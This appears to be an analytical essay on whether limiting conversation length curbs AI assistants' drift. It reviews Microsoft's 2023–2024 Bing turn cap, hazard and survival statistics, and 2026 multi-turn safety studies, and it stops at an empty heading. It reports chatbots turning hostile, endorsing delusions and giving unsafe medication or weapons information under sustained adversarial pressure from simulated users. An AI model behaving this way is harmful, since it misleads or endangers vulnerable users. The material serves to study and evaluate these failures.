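# Whether capping conversation length is a sound control for behavioral drift in AI assistants

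## The case for capping conversation length

Some developers of AI assistants cap how long a conversation can run before the user has to start a new one. They usually do this to limit behavioral drift, in which some assistants move away from their intended behavior over a long conversation, for instance by turning hostile or endorsing a user's delusions. The best-known cap is the one Microsoft put on its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and its history includes most of the arguments for and against caps.

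### The Bing cap, 2023 to 2024

Microsoft released the chatbot, a conversational version of its search engine built on OpenAI's GPT-4, to a limited group of testers early that month. Within days the testers were posting strange exchanges. Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* (2023) describes one in which the chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022, so refused to list showings of a film, and called the user "unreasonable and stubborn" for disagreeing. The journalist Kevin Roose published a long session, and Morrin's *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) points out that the boundary-violating material appeared late in it.

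Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or testers could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or off its intended tone. The company explained that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes took on the user's tone. It added that provoking the wrong tone took a lot of prompting, so most people would never see it.

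The cap followed on February 17 (OnMSFT, *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session*, 2023). Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* set the limits at 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one user question and its reply. According to the post, the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns, and only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages.

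If Microsoft counted both sides' messages, 50 messages is about 25 turns. The post gives no figure for sessions between 5 and 25 turns, where the cap would have interrupted the most people, and no failure rate for any turn. The limit was a third of the length at which Microsoft had reported trouble, and Microsoft seems to have based it on how many turns users needed, not on where the model began to fail.

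Microsoft started loosening the cap almost at once. Later in February, after users asked for longer chats, it raised the limit to 6 turns. Its announcement, *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions*, described the original problem as "a handful of cases". Neowin's *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10* (2023) reports that the limit rose to 10 on March 8, which the Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi credited to "steady progress with quality of experience". Five days later, Neowin's *Bing Chat daily turn limits expand to 150* (2023) reported a limit of 15, the length at which the trouble had begun a month before. Microsoft then raised the cap to 20, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit*, and to 30, according to its own *Bing Preview Release Notes*.

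By September 2023 the cap's purpose had largely changed. Users doing research wanted 40 or 50 turns, and OnMSFT's *Microsoft executive says nobody hits the conversation limit of 30* (2023) quotes Microsoft's Mikhail Parakhin replying, "Nobody hits 30, like, seriously". Parakhin described the limit as mostly a brake on automated use and a reminder to open a new conversation when the topic changes. Microsoft's formal description of the product's safeguards, *The new Bing* (2023), had listed the turn limit under the heading "Limiting conversational drift", and the February 2024 version still included that entry (Microsoft, 2024).

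Microsoft removed its limits in stages. *Microsoft lifts free Copilot daily limit* (MSPoweruser, 2024) reported in January 2024 that the daily limit, by then 300 chats, no longer applied to the free version of the chatbot, which Microsoft had renamed Copilot. In April 2024 Microsoft removed the limit on turns per conversation for paying business customers. It is unclear when that limit ended for everyone else. *Copilot* (Chobitsu, 2024), a user's post on a Microsoft support forum dated October 26, 2024, mentions a recent update that removed the limit from the free version and describes a conversation of some 10,000 messages. Based on that one account, the consumer cap ended between February and October 2024. Microsoft's November 2026 transparency note for individual Copilot users (Microsoft, 2026) lists no turn cap among its safeguards, but it does list a notice that may remind people to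 take a break after a long stretch of continuous conversation.

We cannot determine from this history whether the cap reduced drift while it lasted, because Microsoft was changing the product daily while it raised the limit and published no comparison of sessions with and without the cap. The cap may have been a stopgap that better models made unnecessary.

### What a limit acts on

Each time a user sends a message, a chatbot's software assembles a text, called the context, and the model generates a reply from it. The model does not learn from the conversation as it proceeds. Microsoft explains that Bing's context held the new message, recent conversation history, top search results and standing instructions from the developer, which Microsoft called the metaprompt and most people now call the system prompt.

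A session is one conversation, from an empty context until the user or the system starts a new one. At turn 1, the context holds little besides the system prompt and the user's question. At turn 30, it may also hold 29 earlier questions and their replies, and the system prompt is a small part of the whole. If the product has not changed in the meantime, any difference in the model's behavior must come from the text in the context or from chance. A reset is appealing because it clears the accumulated text, so the next message starts a new session.

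Several different controls go under the name of a length limit:

- A turn cap is a hard limit on the number of turns in one session.
- A time limit counts minutes instead. It acts on the user's exposure more than on the model's context, since a fast typist fits many more turns into an hour than a slow one.
- A forced reset clears the context at some point whether or not the user wants it cleared. It need not stop the user from typing on.
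- A break reminder suggests stopping and leaves the decision to the user, so the context keeps growing if the user ignores it.

Bing's limit combined a turn cap with a reset. After the last turn, the user had to click a broom icon and begin a new topic. But a cap can be used without a reset. When the cap rose from 20 turns to 30, Microsoft let users resume conversations that had hit the old limit, with their history intact.

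### Drift and loss of competence

Microsoft used "conversational drift" for replies that were repetitive or unhelpful as well as replies in the wrong tone. These are different problems. An assistant that gets a sum wrong at turn 8 has lost competence, whereas one that insults the user at turn 8, or helps with something it rightly refused at turn 1, has drifted. Much of the evidence that long conversations go badly is about competence, but it often appears in arguments about safety. Morrin, for example, cites the leading study directly after mentioning the Bing cap.

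*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) took 600 instructions from existing tests of coding, database queries, software commands, arithmetic, captioning and summarizing, and split each into pieces that together held the same information. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn. In one arithmetic problem, the first message asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and later messages give the number of snowballs he needs, how fast he makes them and how fast they melt. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were on average 39% lower than when the models received the original instruction in one message. When the models received all the pieces in a single message, they kept about 95% of their score, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

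Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times, so they could also separate a drop in ability from a drop in consistency. A model's score in its best runs (the 90th percentile) fell by 16%, while the gap between its best and worst runs (the 90th and 10th percentiles) rose by 112%. The models could mostly still do the tasks, but they guessed at missing details early on and then relied on their own wrong answers.

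A smaller experiment in the same paper matters more for turn caps than the headline figure does. The researchers split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces and tested them on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The loss appeared with just two pieces, and splitting the instructions further made little difference, so even a cap of two turns would not have prevented it. The loss came from spreading a request over more than one message, which can happen in a very short session.

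Newer models still show the gap. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33% when Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, with some models losing only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the same set-up on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and found that the size of the gap depends on the task and the model. They also replayed finished conversations with every earlier assistant reply replaced by the word "Acknowledged". Final scores rose by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the models' own earlier replies seem to account for a modest part of the problem. The gap also remains when the model can look things up. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna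 lost an average of 5.4 points in answer quality when it worked from retrieved documents.

Researchers disagree about what causes the loss. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute it to a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret them, rather than to a lack of ability. Training can apparently reverse much of the loss. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small open models to reach 92 to 100% of their single-turn performance when requests were split across several turns.

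Whether a cap helps also depends on how quality declines over a conversation. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) scored answers to real patients' follow-up questions on a scale of 0 to 100. GPT-5 dropped from 75.2 to 59.0 after the opening question and then roughly leveled off, while a Llama model got worse at every turn. The later scores are less reliable because only 40 of the 238 conversations ran to the last turn measured. A cap at turn 10 or 20 gains nothing if quality falls once and then holds steady, but it can prevent further losses if quality keeps declining. The same would apply to drift, but a curve for medical accuracy doesn't show how hostility or the encouragement of delusions changes over a conversation.

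### The argument in five premises

The case for a turn cap as a control on drift runs as follows.

1. The per-turn failure rate rises with the length of the session.
2. Length causes the rise.
3. A reset removes the cause.
4. Users do not make up the lost exposure elsewhere.
5. The harm avoided outweighs the use lost.

The per-turn failure rate in premise 1 is the share of replies at a given turn that count as misbehavior. For the premise to hold, a reply at turn 30 must be more likely to go wrong than a reply at turn 3. A higher total of bad replies in long sessions is not enough, because long sessions contain more replies of every kind. The premise also needs a definition of failure, since it could easily be true of one kind and false of another. For example, rudeness might become more frequent as a conversation gets longer while dangerous medical advice does not. Companies have acknowledged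 the general pattern (Morrin notes that OpenAI, too, has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations), but a general acknowledgment does not establish how steeply the failure rate rises or at what turn the rise starts.

Premise 2 holds only if a longer session raises the failure rate for the same user with the same topic and intentions. Long sessions differ from short ones in more than length. The testers who spent two hours with Bing probably had different aims from someone who wants a recipe. Microsoft's two explanations also have different implications for a cap. If the model loses track of which question it is answering, the accumulated text causes the failure and a shorter session should help. If it mirrors a hostile user, what the user writes causes the failure, and length mainly gives the user more time to write it. A cap might still help in that case by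 ending the session before the user provokes a failure, but a determined user could start the provocation sooner.

Premise 3, that a reset removes the cause of drift, holds only if nothing driving the drift survives when the context is cleared, but several things could. Many products now have persistent memory, which carries information about the user from one session to the next. Microsoft, for example, lets Copilot store facts that users ask it to remember. Users can also paste in the old conversation or a summary of it. Laban's team recommends a version of this for lost competence, in which the user of a conversation that has gone wrong asks the model to summarize the requests so far and opens a new chat with the summary. That works if the summary keeps the useful information and drops whatever led the model astray, but a user who carries over a delusional premise or a role-play persona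 may bring the drift along too. Clearing the context also doesn't reset the user's own state of mind.

How much premise 4 matters depends on premise 3. If a reset worked perfectly, a user who hit the limit and came straight back would find the model behaving as well as it did at the first turn, so the number of sessions would not affect drift. If a reset works only in part, ten short sessions in a row may come to resemble one long one. Bing's original limits of 5 turns per session and 50 per day allowed ten full sessions a day. Users could also switch to an uncapped assistant from another company. Some harms are also tied more to total use than to the length of any one session. Morrin describes compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people, with harmful spirals that often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. A session cap reduces these harms only if it leads people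 to use chatbots less overall.

Premise 5 compares a cap's benefits with its drawbacks, and both need numbers. Microsoft's figure is that about 1% of chats have 50 or more messages, so a generous cap would disrupt few sessions but also protect few people. It could still be worth having if the failures in those sessions are grave. Morrin recounts the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with ChatGPT that included more than 3,000 messages. But a cap would also end long sessions that would have gone well, and the cutoff itself might cause some harm. Morrin observes that imposed endings in psychotherapy are associated with poorer outcomes, though that does not prove any particular chatbot rule harmful. How disruptive a cap is also depends on what people use the assistant for. Five turns was a tolerable limit for a search engine in 2023. Microsoft now offers Copilot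 for drafting documents, sending email and managing files over many steps, and the same limit there would stop much ordinary work halfway.

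## Rising risk per turn versus risk that merely adds up

Long conversations contain more failures than short ones even if the model never gets worse. Suppose an assistant has a 0.5% chance of misbehaving on every reply, and that one reply has no effect on the next. A 10-turn session then has about a 5% chance of containing at least one failure, and a 100-turn session has a 39% chance. This difference doesn't show that the assistant deteriorates, because the risk per reply is the same in both sessions. A user who splits the 100 turns into ten sessions of 10 also has a 39% chance of seeing a failure, so a cap would reduce that risk only if it led the user to send fewer messages.

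### Totals that look like deterioration

*TRACE* (2026), a paper on safety over many turns, gives the general form of this arithmetic. The chance of at least one unsafe reply in a conversation is at most the sum of the chances at each turn (here 100 × 0.5%, or 50%), so small risks can accumulate over a long interaction. This is a good reason to lower the risk per turn but not to cap conversation length, because splitting the 100 turns into ten short sessions with the same risk per turn gives the same sum.

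In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found this pattern in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. Ord used results from the research organization METR on 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity, reasoning and machine learning. Agents failed more often on tasks that take humans longer, and a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time explained this about as well as METR's own, more complicated curve. If the risk is constant, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task, even though the second day's work is no harder.

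*PersistBench* (2026) provides similar evidence from conversations. It tests whether assistants misuse what they remember about a user, for instance by bringing a memory into a conversation where it doesn't belong. Gemini 3.1 Pro's failure rate was 64% over three attempts at a single turn. Over whole conversations it was 66%, or 70% if the conversation changed subject partway. A whole conversation was about as risky as three separate attempts, which fits a risk that merely adds up. This evidence is weak, though, because a high rate early and a low rate later could produce the same total.

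Grading whole conversations as pass or fail can also exaggerate deterioration. In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a small image-and-text model that had been safety-trained on single exchanges. It passed 73% of single-turn safety tests but only 27% of multi-turn ones, and they concluded that safe behavior learned from single exchanges does not carry over to longer ones. But a dialogue passed only if its replies averaged at least 2.8 out of 3, and the dialogues averaged about six turns. If each reply independently had a 73% chance of full marks, only 15% of six-turn dialogues would get full marks on every reply. This comparison is rough because the two sets of tests differ in content and the multi-turn pass mark allowed slightly less than full marks, but it shows that a drop of this size could occur without the risk rising from one turn to the next.

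### Failure rate, hazard and survival

The per-turn failure rate, r(t), is the share of replies at turn t that are bad, including those in conversations that have already gone wrong. The hazard, h(t), is the chance of a failure at turn t in a conversation that has had none before.

The hazard and the failure rate at a given turn can differ widely. Suppose 1,000 conversations reach turn 20, and 200 of them have already had a failure. At turn 20, 4 of the other 800 fail for the first time, and 46 of the 200 fail again. The hazard is 4 in 800, or 0.5%, while the failure rate is 50 in 1,000, or 5%.

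The survival curve, S(t), gives the share of conversations that are still free of failure after turn t. To get that far, a conversation has to avoid a first failure at every turn, so

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

With a hazard of 0.5% at every turn, S(100), the share of conversations with no failure in 100 turns, is 0.995^100, or 61%. The other 39% have at least one failure.

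Many conversations end before anything goes wrong, and statisticians call these censored. If a user leaves after turn 8, the first failure might have come at turn 9 or turn 900. Counting censored conversations as successes would make short conversations look safe merely because they were short, and discarding them would leave only the failures. The standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, includes each conversation until it fails or ends. At each turn, it divides the number of first failures by the number of conversations still running without one, which gives the hazard. The formula above then gives the survival curve.

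This works only if the people who leave at a given turn would have faced about the same risk as those who stay. That isn't true when users quit because the assistant is getting irritable, or stay in order to provoke it. In laboratory tests, the script can also affect when failures occur. Hu and colleagues plotted survival over ten turns and found that their original models' curves fell quickly. But their dialogues open safely and introduce the risk at varying turns, so the timing of the failures depends partly on when the script introduced the risk.

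The difference between failure rate and hazard matters for caps because failures may cluster. *ThReadMed-QA*, the test of medical follow-up questions, measures how often one wrong answer directly follows another, to see whether errors compound. In an extreme case, the hazard is 0.5% at every turn, but the first failure makes every later reply in the session bad. A single session of 100 turns then contains about 21.5 bad replies on average, while ten sessions of 10 turns contain about 2.7 in total, because each reset ends any run of failures. The chance of at least one failure is 39% either way, so a survival curve would not show the cap's benefit.

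### When a cap lowers the number of failures

Suppose a user will send N messages in total, with or without a cap. Let A(k) be the average failure rate over the first k turns of a session:

A(k) = [r(1) + r(2) + … + r(k)] / k.

Without a cap, all N turns fall in one session, and the expected number of failures is N × A(N). With a cap of k turns, the user needs N/k sessions. Each has k × A(k) expected failures, so the total is N × A(k). The cap therefore reduces expected failures only if A(k) is smaller than A(N), meaning that the average failure rate per turn is lower over the first k turns than over all N.

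This result holds whether or not failures are independent, because expected numbers of failures add up even when failures cluster. It assumes that a reset fully returns the model to its turn 1 state, that the cap doesn't change how many messages the user sends, and that all failures are equally bad.

The table applies the criterion to 100 turns, with failure rates invented for illustration.

| Failure rate at each turn | Expected failures, one session of 100 | Expected failures with a cap |
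|---|---|---|
| 0.5% throughout | 0.5 | 0.5 (any cap) |
| 0.1% × the turn number | 5.05 | 0.55 (cap of 10) |
| 2% at turn 1, then 0.2% | 0.218 | 0.38 (cap of 10) |
| Rises from 0.2% to 1% by turn 5, then flat | 0.98 | 0.90 (cap of 20) |

The second row shows the case that supporters of caps have in mind. The failure rate climbs steadily to 10% at turn 100, and a cap of 10 turns prevents almost nine in ten failures.

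In the third row, the cap raises the risk because the first turn is ten times as risky as any other, and the user now goes through ten first turns instead of one. An assistant might behave like this if it tends to misjudge opening requests that later messages would clarify.

The fourth row is perhaps the easiest to misread, because a cap of 20 turns prevents only about 8% of the failures even though the failure rate rises fivefold. A study comparing turn 1 with turn 50 would find strong deterioration, but the cap has little effect because 15 of every 20 turns still come after the rise is complete. A cap of 5 turns would bring the total down to 0.60 but interrupt the user 19 times.

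A cap can also reduce failures at one length and increase them at another. Suppose the failure rate is 2% at turn 1, 0.2% from turn 2 to turn 50, and 1% after that. One session of 100 turns then has 0.62 expected failures. Splitting those turns into two sessions of 50 lowers the total to 0.24, and ten sessions of 10 lower it to 0.38, but 25 sessions of 4 raise it to 0.65, which is worse than no cap.

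Engineers face a similar problem when they decide whether to replace a part before it breaks. *Nonoptimality of Planned Replacement in Intervals of Decreasing Failure Rate* proves that the best time for a planned replacement cannot come while the failure rate is decreasing. Likewise, the cap that minimizes expected failures cannot come while the risk per turn is decreasing. If the next turn is safer than the average so far, continuing the conversation lowers the average risk per turn.

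### Falling hazards that come from mixing

A hazard measured across many conversations can have a different shape over time from the hazard within every one of them. Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026) give a medical example in *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*. Half of a population has a constant hazard of 0.5 per unit of time, and the other half has a constant hazard of 0.1, so the pooled hazard starts at 0.3. The high-risk half dies sooner. By time 5 it makes up 12% of the survivors, and the pooled hazard has dropped to about 0.15. The pooled hazard keeps falling toward 0.1, although no individual's risk changes.

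Conversations could differ in the same way, since some people want a recipe and others are trying to provoke the assistant. The pooled hazard would then be high at first and low later, as in the third row of the table. A cap would make no difference, because each user would bring the same constant risk to every new session, but a developer looking at the pooled hazard might conclude that a cap would do harm. If conversations continue after a failure, counting all failures rather than only the first avoids this mistake, because the fragile conversations stay in the count.

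In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant-risk model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after the analyst Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve to METR's results. The curve's shape parameter is below 1 if the hazard falls over time, 1 if it is constant and above 1 if it rises. Hamilton's estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6, and Ord found them convincing. But Ord had warned in a footnote to an earlier paper that averaging over easier and harder tasks could produce an apparent decline.

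Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, backed that warning with a proof. If tasks differ in difficulty, a pooled curve with a shape of 0.6 is compatible with any shape of 0.6 or more within individual tasks, including shapes where the hazard rises. Hamilton's fits therefore cannot show that agents get safer as a task goes on.

Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. If some tasks are harder than others, runs of the same task will tend to succeed or fail together. Zhao reanalyzed METR's repeated runs on this basis and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard in any model, and signs of a rising hazard in several of the strongest. Both results assume that the opening of a long task is as hard as a short task with the same steps.

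Zhao's own experiments show that this assumption can fail. In the first, the open model Qwen3-8B worked through chains of simple arithmetic, solving each of 100 problems eight times at each length. When the task ended at step 24, 697 of 800 runs got all the steps right. When the same 24 steps opened a 48-step task, only 573 did. In a later experiment, most of the difference was traced to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When the model was given steps 25 to 48 as a fresh task in that experiment, the error rate returned to that of a short task.

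That last result suggests that resets may help, but the model did all the steps in a single reply, and the fresh task started from a correct intermediate value that the experimenter supplied. A user who opens a new chat after a long conversation may have nothing as reliable to start from.

### Hazards measured over many turns

Two studies have applied survival analysis to models' behavior over successive turns, but neither measured the kinds of harmful replies that matter most in judging a length cap.

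*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) used a version of the marshmallow test, an experiment on self-control in children. At each of 20 steps, a model could eat its marshmallow, which ended the game, or wait. If it waited through all 20 steps, it received two. The researchers ran the game 84,540 times across eight models. They varied whether the model could see what other players did, whether it had to question itself before deciding, and what persona it played, such as a child or someone who craves marshmallows. They treated runs that lasted all 20 steps as censored.

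About 17% of the runs ended early, and 6.2% ended at the very first step. Based on these totals, the average risk of ending at each of the other 19 steps was about 0.7%. Restarting the game halfway through would therefore replace a low-risk step with a high-risk one.

The shape of the hazard differed between models:

- GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had low and nearly flat hazards.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 had a peak in the first few steps.
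- Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had an early peak and a second rise over the last six steps.

These groups are loose. Bogdanov and colleagues class Qwen3-235B as nearly flat in one place and as early-peaking in another.

Some of the early peak may come from mixing fragile and sturdy runs, with the fragile ones failing quickly and leaving the sturdier ones behind. Compared with an adult persona, a child persona multiplied the odds of giving in at a given step by 8.65, and a senior persona by 5.60. When the researchers removed the personas, the early peak shrank and the hazard became flatter. But the personas may instead have raised the risk mainly at the start.

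The game has limited bearing on chat. Its rules allowed the model to eat the marshmallow at any time, so an early finish was impatient rather than harmful. It also had no user who could become hostile, confide a delusion or build up a role-play. Each step added little new information beyond the time elapsed and, in some runs, the other players' choices. Bogdanov and colleagues say the setting is not a proxy for deployment, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. Still, eight models playing the same game produced hazard curves of three different shapes, so a developer cannot assume that the hazard rises with length or that one model's curve holds for another.

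Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, studied conversations closer to ordinary ones, in which a user keeps disputing a correct answer. They asked nine models 700 questions from 39 subjects and kept the conversations in which the first answer was right. They then challenged each answer up to eight times, with messages ranging from "Are you sure?" to insults and false claims of expertise. They defined the event as the first reply in which the model abandoned its correct answer, and censored conversations in which the model kept its answer through all eight challenges. The data covered 36,951 turns.

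The study tested whether changes in the user's messages, which it calls "drift", predict failure. Drift here refers to the user's wording, not the model's behavior. Abrupt drift is the distance in meaning between one user message and the next, which the researchers calculated with a separate language model. Cumulative drift is the running total of those distances. Abrupt drift raised the hazard sharply, with a hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. Higher cumulative drift went with a lower hazard and with times to failure 1.4 to 2.6 times as long. The researchers suggest that models adapt to a conversation that changes gradually.

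Such adaptation would count against caps, because a reset would discard it. But the evidence for it is weak. A running total can grow only while a conversation survives, so longer conversations accumulate more drift for that reason alone. One of the study's main methods summarizes drift over each whole conversation, which leaves it open to this error. The study also found that conversations in the top quarter for cumulative drift failed sooner, after a median of 4.2 rounds, compared with 7.8 or more for low-risk conversations, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

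The finding on abrupt drift looks firmer because it doesn't depend on a running total. But the challenges came from eight fixed templates, all about the same question, so the measure may partly reflect which template came next. The finding is also weak evidence about what happens when a user changes the subject.

Li and colleagues also built a monitor that could serve as an alternative to a fixed cap. It raises an alert when the estimated chance of failure within the next two turns becomes too high. In a test on 140 held-out conversations, it gave advance warning in 76% of those that failed, with a median lead of two turns, and raised a false alarm in 19% of those that did not. A turn cap applies to both groups alike, and one low enough to prevent most of these failures would also have cut off every conversation that did not fail. However, the researchers ran the monitor only on recorded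 conversations, so it is unclear whether acting on its alerts would have prevented the failures.

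## Controlled tests of behavior over many turns

Premise 1 of the case for a cap is that the per-turn failure rate rises as a session gets longer. Several 2026 studies tested this on harmful or unsafe replies, and in most of those that tracked replies turn by turn, later replies were worse than the first. But replies often got worse within the first few turns, and in many of the tests the user was also pressing the model to misbehave. The evidence for the premise is therefore stronger for users who keep pressing the model than for ordinary users.

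### Simulated users who press for a failure

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine chatbots respond to users with mental-health problems. In its method, SIM-VAIL, one language model plays the user and another scores every exchange for "concerning behavior" from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as having a belief confirmed or getting permission for something risky. Each chatbot had three conversations for each of the 30 combinations of vulnerability and aim, making 810 conversations in total. Conversations lasted up to 10 turns, with a median of 8.

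Scores rose as the conversations went on, more steeply for some kinds of user than for others. But the average hides four patterns, which the researchers found with an algorithm that groups similar trajectories:

- Low-risk conversations hardly changed from start to finish.
- In gradual escalation, concern built up over successive turns.
- In early escalation, concern appeared just after the first turn and stayed high.
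- In recovery, concern rose and then fell.

Of the four groups of conversations, a cap suits only those that escalate gradually. It has nothing to prevent in low-risk conversations, and it comes too late for early escalation unless it is set at one or two turns. In a recovering conversation, it might cut the user off just as the chatbot corrects itself. The groups overlap, however. The four-way split scored 0.323 on a standard measure of how well groups separate, which runs from −1 to 1. That was the best score among the options the researchers tried, but it is still low, so many conversations probably fall between two patterns.

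The rising curve may partly reflect how the researchers handled conversations that ended early. The simulated user could stop once it judged that the chatbot had failed, and 766 of the 810 conversations ended before turn 10. To give every trajectory the same length, the researchers repeated the last score until turn 10. They seem to have included these repeated scores when they tested the effect of turn number. That test has 7,289 residual degrees of freedom, which can't exceed the number of data points, but only 6,329 turns took place. A conversation that stopped at its worst moment would then count as staying that bad until turn 10, which would exaggerate the rise if the chatbot would otherwise have recovered.

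Weilnhammer and colleagues checked the effect of early stopping by continuing those 766 conversations to turn 10. The average score for a whole conversation rose by 5.4%, and 83.5% of conversations kept their trajectory type. Early stopping therefore probably doesn't explain the overall pattern.

Pressure from the user is harder to rule out. The simulated users had instructions to stay in character while planning messages likely to produce a safety failure. By turn 8, a chatbot had faced seven such messages, and the user could adapt each one to the replies so far. Turn number and accumulated pressure rose together, so SIM-VAIL cannot separate their effects. A real user who applied no such pressure might see a much flatter curve over eight turns.

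The scores are more reliable for averages than for single exchanges. Two judge models from different companies agreed closely on whole conversations, with a correlation of 0.91. When 27 doctors rated 375 individual exchanges, their ratings correlated with the judge's at only 0.49. Two doctors rating the same exchange agreed even less (0.41), so the judge was about as reliable as a second doctor. Random disagreement of this kind adds noise to a curve of scores but doesn't systematically change its slope.

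The scores may also be biased toward Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored the individual turns and was one of the nine chatbots tested. Models in the study scored their own conversations 0.9 points lower on average than other judges did. Sonnet 4.5 had the best safety record of the nine, even when GPT-5 played both the user and the judge, although its average score then rose from 1.02 to 1.9.

Two further experiments changed a single message. The researchers found the first reply that scored 7 or higher in each of roughly 500 conversations. In one experiment, they replaced the user message just before that reply with a calmer version and had the chatbot answer again. For comparison, they also had it answer the original message again. The calmer message led to much safer replies, even though the earlier context was the same.

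In the other experiment, they replaced the bad reply itself with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next reply improved. Over five further turns, its scores averaged 0.41 points lower than in an unedited copy of the conversation, with no clear sign that the benefit was fading.

The calmer user message had about four times as large an effect as the safer reply, relative to each effect's variability (the t-statistics were 38.3 and 9.3). This counts somewhat against caps, because a cap doesn't change what the user writes next. However, a reset removes every earlier reply rather than one, and neither experiment cleared the context while keeping the user's message. The calmer message may also have worked simply by asking for less. The second experiment suggests an alternative to ending the conversation, since correcting one bad reply brought a small, lasting improvement.

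### Losses in the first few replies

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open models under persistent pressure in much longer conversations. They used two harmful requests, one for specialized medical advice and one for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a separate safety classifier labeled every reply safe or unsafe. Conversations continued after an unsafe reply, so the results are failure rates rather than hazards.

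The researchers measured length as "depth", which counts messages from both sides. The opening request is depth 0 and the first reply is depth 1, so depth 11 is the sixth reply and depth 101 is the fifty-first. For the shorter conversations, they generated two alternatives at each step and scored every branch. For the longer ones, they sampled 2,500 conversations for each model and request.

On the medical request, 90% of first replies from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B were safe, compared with 46% of sixth replies and 28% of fifty-first replies. The safe rate fell 44 points over the first five follow-ups and 18 over the next 45. In all six combinations of model and request, between two-thirds and three-quarters of the total loss had happened by the sixth reply. Salmani and Lewis put the start of the decline at around depth 3 or 4, about the second reply.

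A cap at 20 or 30 turns, like Bing's later limits, would come after most of this decline. As a rough estimate, if GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate changed in straight lines between the three measured points, it would average about 60% over 51 replies, 50% over the first 20 and 32% over the first 6. If resets worked perfectly and the user sent the same number of messages, a cap of 20 turns would prevent about a sixth of the unsafe replies. A cap of 6 would prevent almost half, but about a third of the replies to this user would still be unsafe.

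Part of the early rise might occur because conversations that fail once keep failing. If GPT-OSS-20B had a 10% chance of a first failure at every reply and never recovered, 47% of conversations would be failing by the sixth reply, close to the observed 54%. But four of the six combinations began with no unsafe replies, so in those the chance of a first failure must have risen after the first reply.

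The study also gives some reason to think that the earlier conversation affects the assistant's replies. As the long conversations went on, the classifier rated more of the simulated user's messages as safe, but the assistant's replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier concessions may have encouraged later ones. They add that a mildly worded follow-up can still pursue a harmful aim, and that they did not isolate the effect of length.

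An even faster loss appears in a test that sent every model the same user messages, whatever it had replied. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) tested eight models on 500 three-turn medical scenarios, written with the help of language models and physician reviewers. The user first describes a serious condition, says they intend to treat it themselves and asks for guidance on medication. Two follow-ups pursue the same goal in different words, for instance by asking what doctors normally prescribe. A reply counted as unsafe if it made the plan easier to carry out, for example by recommending a drug or giving a dose.

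Across the 4,000 conversations, 26.4% of replies were unsafe at turn 1, 63.0% at turn 2 and 53.1% at turn 3. The unsafe rate rose for all eight models at turn 2. At turn 3 it fell for seven of them and stayed at 83.4% for Llama 4 Maverick. Rates differed greatly between models: Grok 4.3 went from 14.8% to 25.8% and then 12.0%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 25.8% to 91.2% and then 86.4%.

The hazard, meaning the share of still-safe conversations that become unsafe at a given turn, fell more sharply than the failure rate. Of the 2,915 conversations with a safe first reply, 53.7% became unsafe at turn 2. Of the 1,350 that were still safe after turn 2, only 16.6% became unsafe at turn 3. Some models also recovered, and 495 of the 2,521 conversations that were unsafe at turn 2 had a safe reply at turn 3, although the user already had the information by then.

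These changes may depend more on the questions asked than on the number of turns. After a safe first reply, follow-ups about what other people take drew unsafe replies 79.9% of the time, compared with 21.5% for follow-ups about pharmacies and obtaining the drug. A different mix of questions at turn 3 could therefore explain some of the improvement at that turn. The labels look reliable, since GPT-4o, which assigned them, agreed with two physicians' joint judgment on 94.3% of a sample of 1,200 replies.

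TAF-MED also shows how a reset could remove a failure from the statistics without making the user safer. Jamil and Schmitt treat otherwise acceptable general information about medication as unsafe because the user has already announced a plan to self-treat. If a cap forced a new session after turn 1, the user could still ask what doctors normally prescribe, but the model would have no record of the plan. It might give the same answer, which would no longer count as a failure.

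### Pushback at the same point in a conversation

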